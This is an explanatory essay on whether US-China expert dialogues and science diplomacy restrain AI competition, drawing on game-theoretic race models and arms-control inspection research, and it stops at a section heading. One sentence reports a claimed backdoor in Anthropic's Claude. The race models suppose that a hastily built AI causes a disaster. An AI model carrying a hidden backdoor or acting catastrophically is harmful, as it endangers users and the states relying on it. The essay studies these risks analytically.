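# Do international networks of scientists and diplomats restrain competition between states over AI?

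## What the networks are and what they are meant to do

The United States and China are home to most of the world's leading AI companies, and each government sees the other's progress partly as a threat to its security. Scientists, company researchers, retired generals and former diplomats from both countries still meet several times a year. Governments send delegates to summits and expert panels, and programmers in both countries download one another's papers, code and models. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026), published shortly before a planned meeting between the two presidents, describes an informal network of dialogues at think tanks and universities on the dangers that both countries face from AI.

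People who organise and pay for this contact hope it will help governments bargain more predictably and compete less recklessly. They say it does this by building trust, letting each side see what the other is doing and giving both something to lose.

### Official and unofficial talks

In May 2024, envoys of the American and Chinese governments met in Geneva for their first official dialogue on AI. Diplomats call such talks between governments Track 1. At about the same time, a group of American and Chinese former officials and experts met in Thailand for Track 2 talks, in which participants have no authority to commit their governments to anything.

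DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes the Thai meeting. The American side included Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who spoke only anonymously. They planned to finish a set of standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents. The meeting was closed to outsiders, and the two Americans asked the news site to publish nothing until the talks were over. Most Track 2 meetings are similarly off the record, so nobody may publicly report who said what, though some release an agreed text. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), for instance, came out of off-the-record talks in Beijing and lists the delegates and their joint recommendations.

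The meetings are kept secret from the public much more than from governments. Before flying to Thailand, the American team met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging-technology offices, and it planned to meet them again afterwards. The anonymous participant assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information for Chinese intelligence, and did not mind because the information would reach the Chinese government faster that way. After another Track 2 meeting on security, held in Guizhou in October 2025, the American delegates met a senior vice foreign minister and then the US ambassador in Beijing, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Practitioners call this passage of ideas and information from an unofficial dialogue to government decision-makers "transfer", and it distinguishes such a dialogue from a seminar.

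Track 1.5 dialogues fall between the two. They are unofficial, but some serving officials take part, usually in a personal capacity. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026) describes one where people from Chinese government departments and think tanks met Americans from the Asia Society and other organisations. Newsgd reported that the Asia Society's co-host was the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, which makes it hard to call the Chinese side unofficial.

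The line between Track 1.5 and Track 2 is blurry elsewhere too. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, written from the point of view of a charity that funds such meetings, mostly avoids the term Track 1.5, because Chinese participants in any track need the party-state's permission to attend and both sides expect to brief their governments. On the American side, two analysts from the Congressional Research Service, which works for the US Congress, appear on the guest list of a May 2026 conference billed as Track 2, printed in Thornton and Sparkman's *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization* (2026).

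Governments have their own reasons to tolerate these networks. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who has spent seven years in one of these dialogues, said that officials don't have time to discuss a single topic for 100 hours. Outsiders have that time, and a government can disown whatever they come up with.

### The security dilemma

The case for contact usually begins with the security dilemma, a spiral in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Suppose the United States builds a large computing cluster to train models that find and repair security holes in its power grid's software. The same models could also find holes to attack. Chinese planners can see the building by satellite but not what happens inside it, so they assume the worse use, order their own cluster and cut the time for safety testing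 to keep up. American planners see the order and conclude that they were right to worry. Although neither country meant to attack, both now have more dangerous systems that are less thoroughly tested.

Founders Pledge points out that two features of AI make the guessing harder. Outsiders can count missile silos from orbit but have no comparable way to check software. Methods for making a model safer also often make it more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, does both by training a model towards the kinds of answers that people rate highly. A rival could therefore easily mistake a safety programme for an attempt to get ahead.

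Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, sees the start of such a spiral in recent events. Washington restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots on cybersecurity grounds. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba then barred its staff from using it. Xiao also worries that a government that distrusts its rival may mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack and have little time to discover the error.

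All of this assumes that the fear that the other side seeks dominance is mistaken. If one side does seek dominance, better information will confirm the other's fear and may speed up the race. Such an aim is plausible, since the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for American technological dominance in AI.

### Trust, transparency, interdependence and predictable negotiation

Advocates of contact promise several remedies for the spiral and tend to mention them together, though they are distinct. Trust here means one side's estimate of how likely the other is to keep to restraint if the first side does. Transparency is how much each side can learn about the other's capabilities and intentions, and how soon. Interdependence means that both sides would lose something they value if either broke off relations. A negotiation is predictable when each side knows when and with whom it will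 next talk, what the terms mean and which proposals the other will consider.

Transparency does not require trust. A careful observer at a dialogue can learn from who attends, who defers to whom and whether anyone listens to the safety scientist, even if every prepared statement is false. What the observer learns may also lower trust, if the rival turns out to be careless or hostile. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends engagement as a way for each country to learn which safety practices the other follows. Transparency does not require trade either. The United States and the Soviet Union photographed each other's missile fields by satellite for decades while trading little.

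States that depend on each other can likewise remain deeply suspicious of each other, and each can use the other's dependence as leverage. China depends on advanced semiconductors and the United States on critical minerals, and several people at the conference that Thornton and Sparkman describe hoped that this "mutual vulnerability" would encourage restraint. Others there thought its deterrent effect was weakening, because each government now believes it can absorb more economic harm than it once assumed. The delegates to the digital economy dialogue agreed that full decoupling would be "unbearable", but the Chinese delegates also described their country's controls on rare earth exports as a response to American controls on chips.

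Predictability is also possible without trust. The best example in AI is an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run since October 2019, with much the same people each time. They met in third countries and, during the pandemic, online (Brookings 2025). Edelman says that the dialogue rests on mutual interest and that the two governments do not trust each other on these issues. Much of the work has been on terminology. At the ninth meeting, in Munich, the teams compared their government agencies' published definitions of six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems", without trying to merge them, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. These comparisons are useful because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both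 "safety" and "security", so two delegations can agree to discuss AI safety and arrive with different subjects in mind.

The official Geneva talks of 2024 went wrong in a similar way. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who takes part in the dialogue with Tsinghua, called them "shambolic" because the two sides had not done the preparatory work and came with different expectations of the agenda. The two sides depended heavily on each other at the time, but that did not help.

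Ireland and New Zealand trust each other even though they trade little, do not inspect each other's laboratories and hold no regular arms talks. If either promised to restrain its AI programme, the other would not worry that it might break the promise.

### Science diplomacy

Many of these networks grew out of an older idea, that scientists are especially well placed to talk across political divides. The Royal Society's *New frontiers in science diplomacy* (2010), a joint report by Britain's academy of science and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), made the term popular and gave it three senses:

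- Science in diplomacy is scientific advice to people who make foreign policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change provides it.
- Diplomacy for science is the use of diplomacy to make international research possible, as with the multinational ITER fusion reactor.
- Science for diplomacy is scientific cooperation that is meant to improve relations between countries. SESAME, a laboratory in Jordan whose founding members include both Israel and Iran, is the usual example.

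Track 2 dialogues counted as science for diplomacy. Hopes for them rested on a large assumption, stated in the Royal Society's *Science as a diplomatic tool* (2010), that rationality, transparency and universality are the same everywhere and so can help to build trust between nations.

Klaus Gottstein, a German scientist who served as science attaché in Washington, had made a more modest version of the case. In the early 1970s West Germany decided to buy some of its reactor fuel from the Soviet Union, and American officials wondered whether their ally was drifting away. In *Scientific Culture and Its Role in International Negotiations*, Gottstein recalls using facts and analysis to reassure them that the purchase was purely commercial. This is one man's recollection of a dispute between allies. He thought that scientists' informality and habit of working abroad helped in such conversations,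 but conceded that scientists propose technical solutions with too little regard for politics and that diplomats sometimes dismiss them as "eggheads".

The Royal Society's *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (February 2025), again written with the AAAS, replaces the three senses of science diplomacy, which people kept confusing, with two broad headings: science impacting diplomacy and diplomacy impacting science. More importantly, the two academies now accept that leading scientific nations may not share the same research values. They treat research security, the protection of research from theft and from military use by a rival, as a legitimate concern that scientists must weigh, whereas in 2010 they had treated the military uses of civilian research mainly as an obstacle to cooperation, to be overcome. They also call science diplomacy a tool that a state can use for rivalry as readily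 as for peace. When the United States and China renewed their agreement on science and technology, they left out AI and semiconductors.

Global Challenges' *Evolving Paradigms in Science and Tech Diplomacy* (2025) traces the darker tone to events including the pandemic, the break with Russian science after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and the US Justice Department's "China Initiative" of 2018 to 2022. Under that initiative, the department pursued researchers over suspected transfers to China, which frightened others away from collaboration. AI is close to the worst case for the 2010 view because the two states are competing over the science itself.

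### The main networks

The networks differ a great deal in how close they stand to governments, and in whether Americans and Chinese meet in them at all.

| Network | Start | Who takes part | How often | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash Conferences | 1957 | Scientists and former officials from rival states, as individuals | A conference every year or two, with smaller workshops | Private advice, public statements |
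| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue | October 2019 | US and Chinese experts on AI and security | 14 rounds by June 2026 | Glossary of AI terms, research reports |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | October 2023 | Senior AI scientists from China and Western countries | About once or twice a year | Short joint statements |
| International AI Safety Report | Commissioned November 2023 | More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | Yearly, with shorter updates | Review of the evidence on AI risks |
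| Network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | Government bodies of nine countries and the EU at launch, including the US but not China | Periodic meetings and joint exercises | Shared methods for testing models |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the Dialogue | Yearly | Panel's report, which the Dialogue discusses |
| AI summits | November 2023 | Governments, companies, researchers | Every 6 to 12 months | Declarations, voluntary company pledges |
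| Shared online platforms | 1991 for preprints, 2008 for GitHub | Researchers and programmers in most countries | Continuous | Papers, code, downloadable models |

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the count of Brookings-Tsinghua rounds in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The platforms differ from the other networks because nobody deliberates on them. Any effect they have on relations between states comes through openness and mutual dependence.

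### Three claims to test

Enthusiasts for these networks make at least three claims, and evidence for one often does duty for another.

The most modest claim is that networks change how their members think. Shanahan says that American and Chinese experts talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both sides published their definitions. That is believable, but it concerns only the participants. Organisers invite people who are willing to come, many of whom may already have favoured cooperation, and a participant who forms a new opinion may have nobody in government to tell. Founders Pledge, which has good reason to be hopeful, finds it unclear how changes in individual attitudes would change a nation's attitude.

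A bolder claim is that networks change what governments discuss in negotiations, how they frame it and what they agree. The anonymous American at the Thai meeting thought that without Track 2, AI would probably not have been among the results of the Biden-Xi summit of November 2023. Checking this would require tracing the idea from the dialogue into official papers, then working out whether it would have got there anyway. ChatGPT had appeared a year before the summit, and the two leaders would have known that AI mattered without being told by participants in a dialogue. The cause may also run the other way, since governments that have already decided to talk are more likely to let their experts meet.

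The most important claim is that networks change how states compete, that is, how fast they build, what they test before release, and what they deny each other. An agreement can leave these unchanged if it forbids only what neither side was planning, or if both sides compete harder in other areas. Competition could also become safer without an agreement. Carnegie expects the decisions that matter to be made inside each country, for reasons of national interest. If a Chinese laboratory adopted a safety test that its staff had heard about from Americans at a dialogue, the network would have made the race a little less dangerous, but no record of any negotiation would show it.

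## Theory: how contact between experts could restrain states, and when it could not

A meeting between experts can restrain rival states only if it changes some of the experts' minds, perhaps about how dangerous a technology is or what the other country wants. Their new beliefs must then reach officials at home. Those officials must change what their government does, and the rival government must notice and respond with restraint of its own.

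The chain can break at any point, even the last. If one government slows down and its rival does not, the first will probably speed up again, unless the change was worth making anyway, as a better safety test might be. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps after the meeting has a 50% chance of following from the one before. The whole chain would then succeed about 6% of the time, or 41% if the chance were 80% per step. A lively meeting is therefore weak evidence of any effect on governments. Dialogues could still be good value at such odds, since a session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, according to Founders Pledge.

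Founders Pledge describes one case in which the whole chain seems to have worked. In 2020 parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker who worked at the Pentagon at the time said that Chinese officials signalled this fear through unofficial dialogues with American institutions. The Pentagon's leaders heard of it and telephoned their Chinese counterparts to say that no attack was coming. General Mark Milley reportedly promised to call ahead if one ever was. This unnamed policymaker is the only source for the dialogues' role, and China had other ways to send the message. The message was also easy to pass on because it was short and urgent and both sides wanted it to get through, advantages that a proposal to limit AI lacks.

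### Seven routes to influence

Many writers on Track 2 promise that meetings will build trust and find common ground, but don't explain how that would change what a state does. Founders Pledge tried to explain it with seven "theories of change", a term charities use for accounts of how a grant leads to a result. The theories cover different steps between a meeting and a state's actions.

Unofficial dialogues can keep contact going through political change. A president with no interest in talks may hold office for four years while AI advances. An unofficial dialogue can continue during that time, bring in officials who have just lost their jobs and pass its work to the next administration. Founders Pledge thinks that some dialogues lean slightly to the left and recommends inviting more conservatives, partly because Republican presidents have found it easier to get treaties through the Senate.

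Exchanging information works by changing what people believe, and advocates hope it will bring transparency and trust. Organisers say that Chinese participants often read prepared statements in formal sessions and speak more candidly afterwards, sometimes over a drink. Analysts can then compare what a delegate said with other evidence, such as shipments of computer chips.

Two of the theories concern how ideas pass from dialogues into government. One is that a dialogue can draw officials' attention to a danger they have been too busy to worry about. Founders Pledge considers this the strongest of the seven theories, especially for China, where foreign charities can hardly lobby. It cites the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who found that in the Soviet Union an idea supported by the general secretary could prevail despite strong opposition from lower down. Presumably an idea that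 the leader disliked could not be adopted any other way. The other theory is that dialogues train experts who later take government jobs and apply what they learned there.

Two more theories concern how dialogues could affect policy. Political scientists sometimes describe lobbying as free labour for legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. Founders Pledge thinks Track 2 dialogues can likewise provide a "diplomatic subsidy", in which outside experts do work that diplomats lack the time or technical knowledge to do, such as drafting definitions or working out how to monitor a limit. This doesn't require anyone to change their mind, but the diplomats must already want an agreement. Dialogues can also support official talks directly. Officials may ask an unofficial delegate to suggest an idea, and learn from the reaction whether it is safe to propose it themselves.

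The last theory is that people who have met at dialogues can act as a backchannel in a crisis, as in 2020. A rival government is more likely to answer the other side's step with restraint if someone it knows has explained what the step means.

All these routes can also carry falsehoods. The Soviet and East German security services put money and agents into Western peace movements during the Cold War. A delegation that exaggerated its country's progress in AI could speed up the race the organisers hoped to slow. Founders Pledge says it has only partly validated its theories.

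### Epistemic communities

Political scientists have a more general account of how experts influence governments. It concerns epistemic communities, which are networks of like-minded experts whom governments consult. Peter Haas made the term widely known in 1992, when he edited a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), an article in that issue, gives the definition that the contributors used. Members have a reputation for competence in their field and share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging whether a claim is true, and a policy project.

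Haas's main idea was that governments facing a technical problem often do not know what their own interests are, so they ask people they consider experts. A minister who wants to prevent an AI disaster must first find out whether the greatest danger is terrorists using a model, the model itself, or falling behind a rival. The experts who answer that question do much to determine the policy.

Many AI dialogues do not meet the definition. Their organisers pick generals, diplomats and scientists to represent two opposed countries, and these people may share no policy project. Senior scientists who sign joint statements about catastrophic risks come closer to meeting it. But other prominent researchers dispute how likely a catastrophe is, so a government that dislikes their advice can find different advisers.

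Adler's case, the thinking behind the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, suggests that the international part of such a network may matter less than the domestic part. The community he describes was an American coalition of factions held together partly by common opponents. The US government adopted the community's ideas as a basis for negotiation, and they spread to the Soviet Union. Adler stresses that governments select among the ideas on offer, so experts may look influential because they were recommending what a government already wanted to do.

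### When restraint pays

Suppose officials on both sides have come to favor restraint. Whether it lasts depends on what each side would gain by cheating. The following game illustrates this with invented numbers.

Each month, two states choose whether to restrain their AI programmes or race. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In any single month, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by holding back.

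Repetition can change this, because a state that cheats today may lose the other's restraint tomorrow. Suppose that each holds back until it sees the other racing, and then races for good. Let d be the weight that a government puts on next month compared with this one, and let k be the number of months before the rival sees the cheating. An honest state gets 3 every month. A cheat gets 5 for k months and 1 from then on. Adding up the payoffs, with later months discounted, shows that restraint is at least as good as cheating when

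d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At d = 0.9, permanent restraint is worth 30. Cheating that stays hidden for six months is worth 28.7 (0.9^6 is 0.53), so restraint holds. If cheating stays hidden for seven months, it is worth 30.9 (0.9^7 is 0.48), and restraint fails.

Transparency could therefore preserve an agreement between governments that dislike each other just by cutting the delay from seven months to six. Regular meetings could help to cut it if the delegates know what their laboratories are doing and reveal it, even by accident. Meetings could also settle what counts as racing. Two governments that both want restraint may still race if one regards a large new model for medical research as harmless and the other does not. Permanent racing is also a stable outcome of this game, so each side needs a reason to expect mutual restraint instead, which predictable negotiation could provide.

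Interdependence restrains states by increasing their losses from a breakdown. If each state also lost half a point a month in trade after a breakdown, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.44, and restraint would hold even with seven months of concealment.

These gains are small compared with the effect of a larger prize. If a government expected lasting military dominance from racing alone, and valued it at 20 a month instead of 5, the threshold would be 0.89. Restraint would then fail if cheating stayed hidden for two months. If a victory ended the competition altogether, the loser could not retaliate, so the argument from repetition would no longer apply.

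### How much trust, and how to earn it

In this game, each state knows how its rival will respond to restraint, but real governments have to estimate it. Their trust in a rival is that estimate, and Bayes's rule is the standard formula for revising it when new evidence arrives.

Suppose that American officials put the probability that China would keep to restraint, if the United States did so too, at 0.3. A Chinese delegate then makes a friendly statement at a dialogue. The officials think that a trustworthy government would send such a message with probability 0.9. An untrustworthy one would send it with probability 0.7, because talk costs nothing. Their new estimate should be

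(0.3 × 0.9)/(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.36.

Suppose instead that China makes a large sacrifice, such as delaying a powerful model for months so that foreign experts can test it. If a trustworthy government would do this with probability 0.6 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.1, the estimated probability that China's government is trustworthy rises from 0.3 to 0.72.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, used a model to show that trustworthy states can reassure each other with such costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for cooperation. The gap between 0.6 and 0.1 in the example depends on that difference. If an aggressive state would find the gesture just as easy, it would make the gesture too, and nobody would learn anything from it. Kydd applied his model to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader who set out to reassure the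 West at the end of the Cold War.

Experts usually cannot make sacrifices on behalf of their governments, but they can explain how much a government gave up. American officials might suspect that the months of testing also made the Chinese model more useful, so that even an untrustworthy China would have delayed it with probability 0.4. The delay would then raise their trust only to 0.39. A scientist who could show that the testing was a real sacrifice would make up much of the difference.

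Repeated friendly statements can also raise trust, but by less than their number suggests. Five independent statements like the one above would raise it from 0.3 to 0.60. But five delegates following the same instructions are hardly independent, so the officials should count their statements as little more than one. Once everyone knows that a government could make a gesture that requires real sacrifice, it also looks worse if it declines. With the original numbers, refusing the delay would lower trust from 0.3 to 0.16.

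How much a government needs to trust a rival depends on how soon it would discover that it had been wrong. In the earlier game with d = 0.9, suppose that an untrustworthy rival races in secret from the start, and that a trustworthy one holds back until it sees racing. A state can either hold back until it sees racing or race in secret itself. The table shows the minimum trust at which holding back is the better choice.

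| Months before racing is seen | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.79 |
| 7 | No amount is enough |

If racing is discovered within three months, the officials' initial trust of 0.3 is enough. If discovery takes five months, the friendly statement does not raise trust enough, but the costly act does. At six months, neither does. A network that exposed racing a few months earlier could therefore do more good than one that built goodwill among its members.

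### When information makes a race more dangerous

So far, seeing more of the rival has only helped. In some models of technology races it makes a disaster more likely.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

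They then asked how much safety each team would choose if no team could do better by changing only its own choice. When every team knows every capability, the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and so runs an 80% risk of disaster. When teams know only their own capability, strong teams can be careful, while weak ones take more risks. The winner is then reckless only if all the teams are weak, which is less likely than two strong teams having similar capabilities. The risk is lowest when teams do not know even their own capability.

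For two teams with μ = 2 and enmity e = 1, the paper's formulas give a disaster risk of zero when nobody knows anything, 33% when each team knows only about itself, and 42% when everyone knows everything. Lower enmity reduces the danger in every case. At e = 0.5, the last two risks fall to 19% and 23%. But knowing more can also reduce the danger. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% when each team knows only about itself and 42% when everyone knows everything. The paper's summary is therefore too sweeping when it states that danger grows the more the teams know, though the body of the paper acknowledges such exceptions.

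A dialogue might change both enmity and information. At μ = 2, a dialogue that revealed everything but left the two sides as hostile as before would raise the risk from 33% to 42%, while one that also halved their enmity would lower it to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and pursuing joint projects, and they note that secrecy can hinder trust.

Their model has no room for luck, since the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put luck back in. In their model of two states, the probability of winning depends on the gap in performance and on a number m, which they call decisiveness:

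probability of winning = 1/(1 + e^(−m × gap)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20.

Information now has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has little to fear. States that discover they are close together cut corners to get ahead. When races are less decisive, cutting corners gains little even in a close contest, so the first effect is larger. In the main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above 6.

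Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the calming effect with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds within a couple of years, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. American officials might have hurried less had they known the true numbers. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the opposite effect with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose public launch in October 1957 showed Americans how close the contest was and set off the space race. These examples show that both effects are plausible, but they hardly test the model, because nobody can measure m.

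This makes the theory hard to apply to AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field, where nobody knows which idea will work, and high when a technology improves on an existing one. News of each other's progress may therefore be harmful to the two countries if the next advance in AI comes from building larger versions of familiar models, but calming if it comes from an unforeseen idea.

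The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's system can cause one too, both states take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This looks more like AI, where companies in both countries release powerful systems. Neither model includes experts who discover ways to make a system safe with fewer resources. AI safety scientists discuss such methods a great deal when they meet, and sharing them would let both sides be safer without falling behind.

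In other models of this kind, restraint depends on the gap between the rivals and on what they can offer each other. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. In *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard agrees to stay out of one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This bargain needs no outside enforcer because each side does better by keeping it.

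### The price of inspection

If two states can strike a bargain, each benefits from knowing whether the other is keeping it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why states so seldom arrange to find out. Arming is expensive, and two states could in principle save money by agreeing to the settlement that an arms race would produce. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they race instead, because a state can prove it is not cheating by opening its territory to inspectors.

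In one model of arms control, one state may arm in secret and the other may respond by attacking or arming too. If they make a deal, the first state keeps it when its likely loss from getting caught outweighs its likely gain from a successful secret programme. Inspectors must therefore be likely enough to catch cheating (the transparency requirement), but they must not learn so much that their government would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal (the security requirement). Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

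Coe and Vaynman prove that without this trade-off, a deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat and whether or not either side is aggressive or trusts the other. The result assumes that inspections never raise false alarms. Coe and Vaynman accept that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to keep, since an honest state might be punished. Experts who know each other could help by checking whether an alarm was real before their governments reacted.

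Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a weapons programme. Inspectors who searched these places thoroughly would have learned how to kill or overthrow him, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis do that. American officials took his resistance as a sign of guilt.

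Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily see. They failed to limit armies and aircraft, because civilian factories and conscripts could quickly be turned to war and only inspectors could have monitored them. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have exposed how run-down its forces were.

The trade-off can change, however. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987, after the Americans had devised narrower inspections. These included a sensor at one factory that could show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had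 also concluded that their generals objected to inspection more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength. Experts can help change the trade-off by designing less intrusive inspections and by telling leaders which secrets are worth keeping.

Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over two centuries, but the trade-off may explain only part of each race. They also judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials wrote at the time, and officials who do not want a deal have an incentive to stress the dangers of inspection. Vaynman has since argued in a book that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make agreement possible. If she is right, an expert network may be valuable largely because it can have a workable plan ready when that happens.

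AI looks like a hard case for arms control. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examined how a technology's mixture of civilian and military uses affects such agreements. Vaynman and Volpe return to the subject in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection about the race to build AI that can do most of what people can. They argue that military and civilian AI are often the same, so inspectors would have to look into a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. They call this a "dead zone" for arms control, and propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware. Inspectors could then look for military AI without examining civilian AI.

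*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a harsher arrangement, in which countries hold back because each threatens to sabotage the other's AI projects. Rivals must be able to see into those projects for the threat to work, but the weak security that lets them see in also lets them do damage. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off therefore applies to spying as well as to inspections.

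### Where the models disagree

These works reach different conclusions about contact between rivals mainly because they make different assumptions about what the states learn and what they can do with it. Reading only one of them could give the impression that contact is plainly good or plainly dangerous.

| Model | What a state learns about its rival | Can they make a deal? | When learning more does harm |
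|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated game (illustration) | Whether it is cheating | Yes | When there are false alarms |
| Armstrong and colleagues | How capable it is | No | Mostly when enmity is high and skill counts for more than cutting corners |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | How capable it is | No | When a small lead almost guarantees victory |
| Coe and Vaynman | Whether it is arming, and often other military secrets | Yes | When the inspecting state can exploit what it finds |

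Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's teams differ over how much luck affects who wins the race. In Emery-Xu's model, m measures how strongly a lead in AI determines the winner, and as m grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong's. Anyone choosing between the two models therefore has to judge how much a small lead matters.

Both race models differ from Coe and Vaynman's repeated game over whether states can make promises. In the race models, each side chooses its level of safety once and cannot make its restraint depend on the other's. Ignorance then makes the race safer. In the repeated game, ignorance prevents restraint, because states will cheat if they cannot see each other's cheating. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information might have a different effect where agreements are possible.

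If no agreement is in prospect, a delegate who reveals that his country is only weeks behind may make the race more reckless. A delegate who can show that his country has kept to an existing agreement makes the race safer, but showing that a laboratory has kept to a limit on AI may involve revealing how good its models are.

Specialists in AI divide along similar lines. In the collection on artificial general intelligence, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues that speed is the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument is sound only if states would stay open during a fast race, but states that think they are close to a decisive advantage have strong reasons to hide their progress.

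### Real conflicts of interest

Many realists, who hold that states mainly seek power and security, think the whole case for contact wrongly assumes that states race because they misunderstand each other. The United States and China both want to lead in AI, and only one can, so they may race even if each understands the other perfectly. In the repeated game, if a state gains enough by racing while the other holds back, almost no amount of transparency will sustain restraint.

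The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, scorns the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. It adds that Washington tends to overlook an opponent's violations to protect the arms control process, and keeps complying with agreements long after the opponent has stopped. People whose careers and friendships depend on a dialogue could easily develop the same habit.

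States can also use talks to compete. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims of negotiation: disarmament, stability and advantage. He finds that governments have often pursued several at once. A state that is behind in AI might sincerely support a dialogue about slowing down because it hopes to catch up.

According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), offensive realists go further and believe that states must assume the worst about each other's intentions, so that even two peaceful states will compete. In the Bayesian example, this means starting with zero trust, which no evidence can raise. Their critics reply that peaceful states should be able to find gestures that give up enough to convince a rival but are not too risky to make. The critics are more convincing about rational states, since intelligence agencies would have little to do if governments never revised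 their estimates. This does not establish that such gestures exist in AI.

Coe and Vaynman answer the realists differently, arguing that a conflict of interest does not by itself make racing sensible, because both sides could save the expense by settling. But a settlement would need inspections that both sides can tolerate, and nobody has yet shown that such inspections are possible for AI.

A more modest reply is that the conflict is real, but misreading a rival makes it more dangerous. The United States would have built missiles in the 1950s anyway, but it built them faster because it believed in hundreds of Soviet missiles that did not exist. Contact between scientists might not have helped, because the belief came partly from deliberate Soviet boasting, which Soviet delegates might have repeated.

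The Soviet biological weapons programme is just as difficult for both sides of the argument. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons and then built the largest programme in history. Ken Alibek, who helped to run it before he defected, claimed that his colleagues took American defensive research as proof that the United States was cheating too. Founders Pledge suggests that exchanges between experts might have corrected this belief. A realist would say that the Soviet Union wanted the weapons and used the American research as an excuse.

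The argument that contact between experts can restrain states is most convincing when a fear rests on a technical mistake. In a 2025 collection, James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a country destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, because the rival can move, hide and disguise them. Karl Mueller adds that leaders might still attack first if they believed a rival was about to gain this ability. Even bitter enemies could both be better off without that belief, and scientists may be able to dispel it if the frightened government will listen to them.

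## Historical cases: scientists' meetings and Cold War arms control

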